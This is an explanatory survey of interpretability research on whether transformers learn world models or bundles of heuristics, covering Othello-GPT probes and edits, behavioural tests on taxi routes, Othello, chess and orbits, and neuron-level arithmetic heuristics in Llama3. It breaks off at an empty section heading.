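Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal, between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs change colour. For example, Black can open at C5, which traps the white disc on D5 against the black disc on E5 and turns it black. One move can flip discs in several lines. A disc may flip many times in a game, so the list of moves does not directly show its current colour.

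Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each of the 60 playable squares had an arbitrary token, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4, that discs have colours or that there is a board at all. The main version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned to predict which moves were legal rather than which were good.

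In new games, the model's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a version without games that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, and its error rate was 0.02%. The model therefore can't be relying on a table of memorised games, but it could still be using a bag of heuristics.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. More flexible probes, with a hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong in the model's best layer. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

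Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. They trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. These probes were 99.6% accurate.

The choice of labels matters because the players alternate. Suppose a direction in the activations has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then has the value +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. White discs also take both values, so a linear probe for black discs cannot separate them from white ones along this direction.

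Some of a probe's accuracy may come from information that is easy to obtain without following the game. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared the Othello probes with a baseline that places every disc but never flips any. The linear probe for black and white did no better than this baseline. The probe for "mine" and "yours" recovered about 93% of what the flips add, so the activations contain the results of the flipping rule.

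The linear probes use 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions have parts in common. Their probe has one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state, and it turns the model's activations into a matrix B. It then calculates

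score for a square and a state = rᵀ B f.

This probe used a vector of 52 numbers for each square and a vector of two for each state. It reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the linear probe's parameters, while a generic compression of the linear probe to about the same size reached 85%. Neighbouring squares also tended to have similar vectors.

This resembles Evans's language of names and predicates, but Lee and colleagues decline to claim that the model itself uses separate parts for squares and states. In Evans's terms, they have shown that a structured theory fits the representation. To show that the structure is also causal, someone would have to change one part, such as the one for "mine", and find that all 64 squares change accordingly.

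In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses the board it represents by changing one square in the representation and checking whether the predicted moves became those legal on the altered board. They adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe decoded the new state. Nanda and colleagues simply added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream.

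Both teams scored the edits the same way. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the model's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

| Edit | Errors per board before the edit | Errors per board after it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: one disc changes colour, reachable board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: one disc changes colour, unreachable board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
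| Nanda and colleagues: one disc changes colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: one disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues: edit after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.10 means about one wrong move in every 20 boards. The result for unreachable boards, which no sequence of legal moves can produce, shows that the later layers respond to the state of the squares even in combinations that never occurred in training.

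The edits work well only if researchers repeat them across several layers. When Li and colleagues changed a disc in one layer, the next layer could change it back, because that layer also drew on information from before the edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that a model may build and use its board gradually, over many layers. Each layer may therefore read and correct the board left by earlier layers.

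In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for a second copy of the board that might compensate for such edits. They deleted the directions their linear probes used at one layer and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were right 33% of the time, which is chance for three options, so that layer has no other linear copy of the board.

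The model may not always use the whole board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer that had all 64 squares right with the first layer that had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes got the moves right in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler circuits can find legal moves when few squares are empty, since most of the remaining squares are then legal. Edits to the model's internal board still changed its predictions at that stage, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler circuits.

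The model is also less reliable late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

### One decision rule, square by square

Editing the model's internal representation of the board shows that later layers use it, but not how earlier layers compute it. In a 2024 interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that the model computes it by combining many rules, each covering a small part of the board.

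Their most detailed example comes from a companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*. It concerns four squares in a line, from A4 on the edge to D4 in the centre:

If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

The label is "yours" because the turn has passed to the other player, and the discs the last move captured belong to that player's opponent.

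The note traces the rule through individual neurons, numbering the layers from 0 to 7. The A4 token and a layer-0 neuron that responds to it together push neuron 421 in layer 1 to activate, which then writes "yours" for B4, C4 and D4 into the residual stream.

Neuron 377, also in layer 0, handles the condition that B4 is occupied. It activates if A4 is the latest move and nobody has played B4, and it then suppresses neuron 421. If B4 appears earlier in the move list, three attention heads carry a signal from that position that keeps neuron 377 inactive. The note does not trace the corresponding check for C4.

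The rule is only a heuristic, because a disc on A4 may capture discs along the edge or a diagonal and leave B4 and C4 alone. In 50 games, neuron 421 behaved as follows when a player moved to A4:

| State of B4 and C4 after the move | Games | Neuron 421 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "yours" | 37 | Active | Correct |
| At least one empty | 6 | Inactive | Correct |
| Neither empty, at least one "mine" | 7 | Active | Wrong for at least one square |

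In the seven games where the rule was wrong, the representation took longer to settle, but later layers corrected it.

The rule also explains only part of the change in how the model represents these squares. In the position where the note's investigation began, the representation of C4 changed to "yours" between layers 0 and 1. Neuron 421 contributed about 37% of that change, and the move to A4 accounted for about 60% of the neuron's activation. The rule therefore explains roughly 0.37 × 0.60, or 22%, of the change. Two other neurons with similar effects contributed much of the rest.

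Lin and colleagues saw signs of the same process elsewhere on the board. The model's representation of a square's state often switched back and forth from layer to layer before settling, as expected if many imperfect rules were adding up. But they worked through only this one rule in such detail, so the claim that thousands of similar rules produce the board is partly an extrapolation.

### From the board to legal moves

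The evidence is broader for the later layers, which use the board to predict legal moves. A move is legal if at least one line from its square contains one or more of the opponent's discs followed by one of the player's own. Lin and colleagues call each such arrangement a board pattern and count 1,036 of them, 15 to 18 for each playable square.

They looked for neurons that activate when any of a small group of patterns occurs, each of which makes the same move legal. They gave each neuron an F1 score, which is 1 if the neuron activates exactly when one of its patterns occurs. Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns. A looser criterion raised the figure to 90.6%.

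Lin and colleagues then ablated these neurons on boards that contained their patterns. In layers 3 to 6, ablating a neuron lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percentage points on average and changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03 points. In layer 7, ablation raised the probability of the move by 15 points, so its neurons suppress moves. The researchers suggest that this suppression evens out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

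Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made. The move count helps predict legal moves because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game and often legal later. These neurons are closer to heuristics than the pattern neurons are, because whether a move is legal doesn't depend on how many moves have been made.

Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation by checking up to four conditions on the board, such as whether C3 is empty. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variance in activation. The rest may respond to longer combinations of conditions or work only in groups.

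Their ablation experiment measured something close to coverage and specificity. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They ablated the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then compared boards with only that pattern (the target boards) to boards with only the other (the control boards). Outside the central 4 × 4 squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value on 34% of the target boards and 8% of the control boards.

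These neurons are therefore fairly specific to their patterns, but on most target boards the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them. Singh and colleagues infer that the model also predicts legal moves through mechanisms they had not found.

Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the model had learned "just a bag of independent heuristics", but they wrote that they could not rule out a single succinct algorithm operating alongside the local rules. Their caution is reasonable, because many neurons could follow local rules while another part of the network follows a general one.

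### A failed test of flipping neurons

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) tests the local rules that flip discs more strictly, after first studying how attention prepares the board. Most heads attend either to the current player's moves or to the opponent's, and they seem to copy each disc's colour from earlier positions in the list of moves. They give more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. An approximation of this copying matched the real attention output on 81.8% of occupied squares. The MLPs would then only have to add the new disc and flip the discs it captures.

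Some neurons appeared to do this flipping. For example, one in layer 1 responded to a new disc on H7, G6 or F5 that captured a diagonal line ending at C2. Maar therefore defined a large set of flipping rules, each specifying a direction, a number of captured discs and a square at the far end of the line. A neuron counted as following a rule if it was sufficiently more active when the rule applied.

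For each move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set the others in the layer to their average activation. If those neurons did the flipping, the layer should still have flipped the right discs. Instead, the layer did no better than when all its neurons were set to their averages, except in later layers, where Maar left many neurons untouched.

Maar calls this "mild evidence" against the theory that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. The experiment covered only one family of rules, and Maar says the code may have contained a bug, since only one example was checked thoroughly.

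Maar's rules may also have been the wrong kind. Neuron 421 responds to a new disc on A4 and to whether the next two squares are occupied, regardless of which disc lies at the far end of the line, so Maar's definitions would not describe it well. Even with better definitions, keeping only a few neurons might fail if each contributes as little as neuron 421 did. The result counts against a tidy set of flipping neurons more than against a bag of overlapping heuristics, and it does not support a single general algorithm.

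### Why the model may need local copies

Readers of the 2024 report objected that a transformer of this kind may have no better option than a bundle of heuristics. A conventional program would use one short procedure for every square and direction. It would start at the new disc, step along the line while the discs belong to the opponent, and flip them if the line ends at one of the player's own discs. Othello-GPT cannot easily reuse a procedure like this.

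One obstacle is that all 64 squares share the same vector. The network applies the same MLP weights at every position in the list of moves, but each position is a moment in the game, not a square on the board. A neuron that detects a pattern beginning at A4 reads the directions for B4, C4 and so on. It cannot detect the same pattern beginning at A5, so the network needs another neuron for that.

The other obstacle is that the model has too few layers to compute the board one move at a time. The discs that move 20 flips depend on the board after move 19, which depends on the board after move 18. If the model completes its board for move 19 in layer 5, only layers 6 and 7 can use it to compute the board for move 20. After two or three moves the model would run out of layers. A game can last 60 moves, so the model cannot have a single flipping component that takes its own finished output as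 its next input. It has to rely on partly computed boards, as in the copying process Maar describes, and correct them as it goes.

If, as this objection suggests, any eight-layer transformer would need separate neurons for separate squares, finding them does not by itself show that training missed a more general solution that was available. One reader suggested comparing the model with a vision transformer that receives each square as its own input position. Such a network could apply the same weights to every square and might learn one procedure for the whole board.

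The objection explains why the model may lack a shared mechanism, but it doesn't show that the local neurons form one. Similarly, a machine without enough memory to store carries might have to use a look-up table for addition, and it still wouldn't be applying a general rule.

### Local rules with a short common description

Another reader proposed counting the local rules as an algorithm if a short description generates them all. When a program checks for legal moves, the processor runs many local checks one after another. If it ran them all at once, they might look like unrelated heuristics, even though a few lines of code had produced them. Computer scientists use a similar idea for circuits, each of which handles inputs of only one size. They call a family of circuits *uniform* if a single program can generate the circuit for every size.

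The 1,036 board patterns do have a short description: any number of the opponent's discs in a straight line, followed by one of the player's own. It even predicts their number. Rows and columns provide 672 patterns and diagonals provide 364. (The total includes 76 for the four central squares, which are always occupied, so 960 patterns can actually make a move legal.)

But a short description is not enough for causal systematicity, since "add a and b" also describes the table of a million sums. The description matters only if something corresponding to it operates in the system. In a program with a loop, changing one instruction changes the check for every square. If a compiler writes the loop out as 1,036 separate checks, changing one does not change the other 1,035. The original code explains why the checks are alike, but it is not involved when they run. The compiled program is therefore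 like the list whose maintenance routine copies corrections to related entries, except that the copying happened before the program started.

The proposal does point to a real difference between kinds of local rule. A neuron that detects a legal pattern exactly applies the rule correctly at one place on the board. It is also much more general than an entry in a table of boards, because it works whatever the other squares contain. Enough such neurons could cover the whole rule without error. The rule for A4, by contrast, checks only whether squares are occupied, a condition that no short version of Othello's flipping rule would generate. As a result, it gave the wrong colour in seven of the 44 games in which its neuron activated.

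The pattern neurons for legal moves therefore come closer to an explicit algorithm than the rules known to build the board. But the number of pattern neurons that count as exact depends on the method. In a thesis on such networks, Zhang used auxiliary networks to extract features from the MLPs and tried to match each feature with a logical rule. The match had an F1 above 0.99 for 58.1% of the features in layer 0, but for only 1.8% in layer 5.

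### Applying the working test

For move choice, the pattern is that a move is legal if and only if it captures at least one disc on the current board, and the candidate for the common factor is the set of board directions. When Nanda and colleagues made edits along these directions, changing a disc's colour removed about 96% of the errors, and erasing a disc removed about 99%. The errors include both newly legal moves that the model missed and changes to predictions that should have stayed the same, so the measure combines coverage with specificity.

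The board is therefore a shared variable with high coverage, with a partial exception in the last part of the game, when the model works out some moves before it works out the board. No component with similar coverage is known in the computation that produces the board. Changing neuron 421, for example, would affect only games in which someone plays A4, and only the state of three squares in those games. This is a tiny part of the flipping rule, and no study described here has found a component that covers much more.

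The model may track empty squares differently. A square stays empty until someone plays there, so the model only has to record which moves have occurred. Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer's attention heads do this by copying information about each earlier move to the current position. Immediately after these heads, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. The same eight heads serve all 60 playable squares, so this is the best candidate for a shared computation in the model. However, the evidence comes from weights and probes rather than from changing the heads.

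*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) presents Othello-GPT as having learned an internal model of both the board and the rules. The edits support the claim about the board much better than the claim about the rules. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda suggests that many early circuits together compute a single board and many later circuits each use it, a description that fits the evidence more closely. Behavioural tests, covered in the next section, raise separate doubts about how coherent the learned model is.

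One way to look for a more general component is to train a model on two sets of rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of ordinary Othello and altered versions of it. Each model used much the same board representation for both games, and board directions found for one game worked almost as well for editing the model's board representation in the other.

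In one altered version of Othello, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a captured line. Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit in the middle layers that controls which game's moves the model favours when the moves so far are legal in both this version and ordinary Othello. Without steering, ordinary Othello's moves received 0.48 of the probability that the model put on moves legal in only one of the games. Steering the circuit one way raised this share to 0.68, and steering it the other way lowered it to 0.01. But steering in the middle layers barely changed the model's representation of the board, so it affected which moves the model chose rather than how it flipped discs.

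In a version whose rules differ more from standard Othello, captured discs disappear instead of changing colour. Steering an early layer did change the model's representation of the board in this version, and the accuracy of a probe for the altered game's board rose from 67.1% to 77.4%. A single steering direction can therefore change how the model updates many squares at once, which no single local rule could do. The direction might adjust a computation that all the squares share, or it might switch the model from one collection of local rules to another, and either would produce the same change in probe accuracy.

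## Tests of behaviour that look for one coherent model of the task

Outputs alone can be evidence against a mechanism, though they cannot identify one. Suppose a network computes the current Othello board and predicts every move from that board alone. Two openings that lead to the same board, with the same player to move, would have to give the same predictions. If the predictions differ, something besides the board must be affecting them. A tester who knows the rules can search for such pairs without examining the network's internals.

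Under the causal-systematicity standard, all the histories that lead to the same state form a pattern, and an internal record of that state could be their common factor. Researchers often call this record, together with the rules for updating it, a *world model*.

### Same state, same continuations

Earlier behavioural tests mostly checked whether a model's most probable next move was legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that a program can do well on this test without keeping any record of the board. In their version of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so a tester has to compare longer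 sequences of moves to check whether a model distinguishes them.

The method covers any task with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model *accepts* a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, here 1%. Some pairs of histories lead to the same state. *Compression* is the share of these pairs for which the model accepts the same continuations after both histories.

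*Distinction* uses pairs of histories that reach different states. It tests continuations that are legal after the first history but not the second, cutting each one off at the step where it becomes illegal. *Recall* is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Among the continuations that the model treats differently after the two histories, *precision* is the share that the true rules also treat differently.

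A small game with two columns, L and R, that hold three discs each can illustrate the compression test. The move sequences LR and RL both leave two spaces in each column, so the same continuations are legal after either. If a model accepts the continuation LLR after one sequence but rejects it after the other, it fails the test on that pair.

The histories LR and LL lead to different states, but either column is a legal next move after both. Column L has two spaces left after LR and one after LL, so a continuation that is legal after LR becomes illegal after LL only at the continuation's second disc in L. The six continuations that end with that disc are LL, LRL, RLL, LRRL, RLRL and RRLL. A model that correctly distinguishes the two histories on only the first of these continuations has a recall of 1/6. A random guesser accepts everything after every history, so its compression is perfect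 and its recall is zero.

Larger tasks have too many continuations to check, so Vafa and colleagues sample 30 from the model after one history and test whether the model also accepts them after the other. A compression pair fails if the model rejects any step in any of the 30.

### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to taxi rides on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride consists of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW", without the intersections in between. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, one on routes that would be shortest in varying traffic, and one on random walks.

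All three models did well on ordinary tests. The next turn they rated most probable was legal nearly 100% of the time, and 97% of the first model's routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. Results were less favourable on the new measures and in an experiment with detours, in which the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

| Training rides | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
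|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes in traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly, but it failed on half of the same-state pairs. It would have passed on all the same-state pairs if the test had used continuations of only one turn.

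Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's routes implied, adding a false street wherever a route needed one. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have required flyovers. To test whether a model with a correct map could produce this through occasional random errors, they randomly relabelled turns in correct routes at the model's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. Random errors are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the control does not cover a model that sometimes confuses one intersection with another, because its errors would be of a different kind.

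### Inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the same random-walk model and found evidence of such confusion. They first found a direction in its activations for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time.

They then edited the taxi's encoded position when it was one move from its destination, shifting it to another intersection that was also one move away but on a different side. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the right move from the new position in more than half of the trials. In a smaller set of trials, edits towards random intersections succeeded 8% of the time.

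The position is therefore a shared variable with high coverage. For each kind of turn, the researchers fitted one linear map from the model's current activations to the next intersection's direction. These maps picked the right intersection 89% of the time when tested at intersections left out of the fitting. This suggests that the model updates the position in a somewhat regular way across the city, but a probe cannot show that one mechanism makes the change. The streets follow no short formula, so even a perfect map of the city would have to store them.

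The errors came from overlap among the directions for more than 4,500 intersections, which share a small subspace. The signal for the true position weakens when a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away, which rarely happened in training. The direction for another intersection can then become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only there.

In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the activations gave the correct intersection at the end of both histories, including in the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. Those 94 failed later, during the continuations, so a low compression score doesn't necessarily mean that the network had lost track of the current intersection. When the researchers kept the histories fixed and moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

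On long routes, a single mechanism can fail the test even if it rarely makes mistakes. Thirty continuations of 60 turns contain 1,800 steps in total. If the mechanism had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each step, it would pass a pair with probability 0.999^1800, or about 0.17. A low score is therefore evidence against a single *reliable* mechanism for the whole domain, but a single noisy mechanism could also produce a low score.

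Interference may not be the whole explanation, since strengthening the correct position after every move raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.69. The reply also does not apply to the other two models, whose behavioural failures did go with a poor internal map. In those models, the same method read the position reliably at only 13% and 17% of intersections, and edits usually worked at only 15% and 17%.

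Other researchers now use the measures to compare training methods. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), for example, applies them to models that learn to predict several turns at once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.65 for smaller models trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one, and 0.71 when the training also included predicting the model's own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on the same two models and measured 0.52 and 0.56, so the score seems to depend a good deal on how researchers implement the test.

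### Othello and chess

Vafa and colleagues also tested two of the Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and the other on random legal games.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games, no detours | Legal games, 10% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
| Random legal moves | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

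Experts avoid bad moves, so championship games contain little evidence to distinguish bad legal moves from illegal ones. This may explain some of the low recall, because a legal move counts as rejected if the model gives it a probability below 1%. It explains the compression score less well, because a bad move is equally bad whichever sequence of moves led to the position.

The random-game model nearly passes, yet Lin and colleagues found many local rules in a model of this kind. These findings are compatible because, if enough local rules correct one another's errors, the model's predictions will depend on the board and very little on the order of moves. Passing the test is evidence that a model treats equivalent histories alike, but a large enough bundle of heuristics can do that too.

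Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the probability threshold is arbitrary, and look for illegal moves instead. They trained 24 chess models and had each play Black against an attacker that chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Every model sometimes replied illegally. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of games against this attacker, 67% against random play, and 17% when White played the model's own preferred legal moves.

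A model fails such a test if it makes one illegal move, so this is another test that a single noisy mechanism would fail. Balogh and Jelasity also used a second attacker, which chose the moves that most increased the error of a board probe. It forced illegal moves in only 54% of games, fewer than random play did. Partly for this reason, they conclude that the boards their probes read have no causal role in most of the models. However, those probes read only the last layer, and a model could use its board in earlier layers, as Othello-GPT seems to.

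### Extrapolating from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what models carry over to new tasks. They *fine-tuned* each model (trained it further) on a small new dataset and looked at how it extrapolated to other inputs. If a model had learned to organise its inputs by the state of the world, its extrapolations should follow that state.

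The Othello test used 100 small tasks, created by labelling boards 0 or 1 at random. Move histories that reached the same board always had the same label. After a model was fine-tuned on 100 examples, the test measured whether the model gave matching labels to other histories with the same board (respecting state) and differing labels to histories with different boards (distinguishing state). On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

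| Transformer | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Accuracy on a separate task: which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello first | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| Not trained on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |

Learning to predict Othello moves did not improve either score. The trained transformer was less likely to separate two boards if they had the same legal moves (0.46) than if they had different ones (0.63). Vafa and colleagues suggest that it groups boards by their legal moves, which is all its original training required.

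The last column complicates this reading because training on Othello helped a great deal with counting discs, which depends on the whole board. The model must therefore contain board information beyond the legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions but remained distinguishable. Fine-tuning also changes the weights and can use traces of the move order that the model keeps alongside its board. Uneven extrapolation therefore shows that the fine-tuned model could use something besides the board, but it does not show that the model has no board.

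The orbital study used a transformer trained on ten million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions of later positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that they explain all the variance. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Its force predictions were poor, and a program that searches for short formulas fitted a different formula to them for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law all five times.

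They concluded that the transformer had pieced together heuristics instead of learning one law. The five formulas are weak evidence for this because they all describe the same fine-tuned model. If no short formula fits that model's predictions, the search may return a different poor fit for each sample. The poor force predictions are better evidence, but only for the narrower claim that the model did not use Newton's law to extrapolate.

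It might have used another law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers on simpler orbits and varied how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force was the better encoded of the two (about 0.999, against 0.9 for the ellipse). This is what one would expect, since over a short time step Δt

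next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A model given only two positions has to compute something close to the acceleration, and therefore the force. A model given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. In these experiments, the longer history gave better predictions.

Liu and colleagues also blame the original study's input format, which represented each coordinate with one of 7,000 tokens that had no built-in order. In the original model, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token's vector reached an R² of only 0.86, too imprecise to calculate distances reliably. Their evidence for the two methods comes only from probes, so it does not show which quantities the models use. But an ellipse with the sun at one focus describes every orbit in their data. A network that relied on this description would be applying a general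 rule, even though it would fail a test for Newton's law.

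## Neuron-level analysis of arithmetic in language models

A language model that answers "226 − 68 =" correctly could be subtracting column by column, looking up a stored answer or combining heuristics. To find out which, Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

The prompts have four tokens: a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign. The two numbers go up to 300. Llama3 has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the model produces the whole answer in one step, without writing down digits or carries.

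The researchers looked for the circuit using only problems that the model answered correctly. Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions (ignoring remainders) and 84% of multiplications. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J get only 30% and 23% of additions right, so for them the analysis covers only a minority of addition problems.

### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

To find the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activation of one attention head or MLP with its activation from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If that component matters, the second prompt's answer, 38, should become more probable and the right answer, 158, less probable. They averaged the two changes:

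effect = ½ × [(rise in probability of 38) / (its old probability) + (fall in probability of 158) / (its new probability)].

For example, if the probability of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.03 and the probability of 158 falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is ½ × (2 + 0.5) = 1.25.

In Llama3-8B, few attention heads have a large effect on arithmetic. Three of them are used in all four operations, and each copies one token (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the final position. Six heads are enough for each of addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needs 20.

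Before this copying, the first MLP adds information about each number. One of its neurons activates for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers ending in 8. MLPs in the second half of the model then combine the information at the final position. A linear probe can read the answer accurately only at that position and only from about layer 16 of 32 onward.

The circuit stayed faithful when the researchers kept only 200 neurons in each of these later MLPs, about 1.5% of the total, and set the others to their average values. This leaves 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each operation. The sets for different operations only partly overlap. On average, two operations share 54% of the neurons in their combined sets.

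### Types of heuristic

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and found patterns that they sorted into five types.

| Type | Condition | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers or the result lies in an interval | Differences from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | One of the numbers or the result leaves a certain remainder | Differences divisible by 8 |
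| Digit pattern | One of the numbers or the result has certain digits in certain places | Sums with a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | Subtractions such as 70 − 70, for which the neuron promotes 0 |
| Multi-result | The result is one of a few unrelated values (division only) | Quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Some neurons respond to both numbers together and directly raise the logits of suitable answers. Others respond to only one number, and their value vectors often carry information for later layers instead of promoting an answer.

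A neuron can respond to a range of results before the model has computed the exact answer. If the residual stream encodes the approximate size of each number, the neuron's key can combine the two sizes and match whenever the total falls within a certain range. A neuron in a late layer could also respond to an answer that earlier layers have computed. A neuron labeled by the range of results it responds to may therefore help calculate the answer or help output it afterward.

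The sum 142 + 122 = 264 shows how several heuristics can select one answer. The first two patterns in the table below are labels the researchers gave to addition neurons in Llama3-8B. The other two are modulo patterns. For simplicity, each heuristic here adds one point to every answer that fits it.

| Candidate | From 240 to 270 | 6 in the tens place | Even | Remainder of 4 when divided by 5 | Total |
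|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **264** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| 262 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 269 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 254 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 164 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No other number fits all four patterns. If the heuristic for even numbers failed to activate, 264 would tie with 269. A fifth heuristic that promoted answers ending in 4 would break the tie, so a model with enough overlapping heuristics can lose one and still answer correctly.

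Real neurons match their labels only roughly. The neuron labelled "240 to 270" most strongly promotes the numbers from 250 to 259, so it would promote 254 more than 264. The ten numbers that the tens-digit neuron promotes most include 263 but not 264. The model reaches the right answer only if many such imprecise contributions add up to favour it.

An automatic procedure assigned the labels. For a pattern that covered k prompts, the procedure listed the k prompts to which the neuron responded most strongly and checked how many fit the pattern. For heuristics that promote answers directly, it also accounted for how much the neuron's value vector promotes the right answer. If at least 60% of the listed prompts fit, the neuron got the label. A neuron could have several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation received at least one.

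Labels for narrow patterns are stronger evidence than labels for broad ones, because a neuron unrelated to a narrow pattern would fall further short of the 60% threshold. Sums from 240 to 270 make up about 9% of all additions in the study, so a neuron unrelated to that pattern would match it on about 9% of its listed prompts. But an unrelated neuron would match the pattern "even first number" on about 50%, since half of all additions have one.

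### What happens when heuristics are removed

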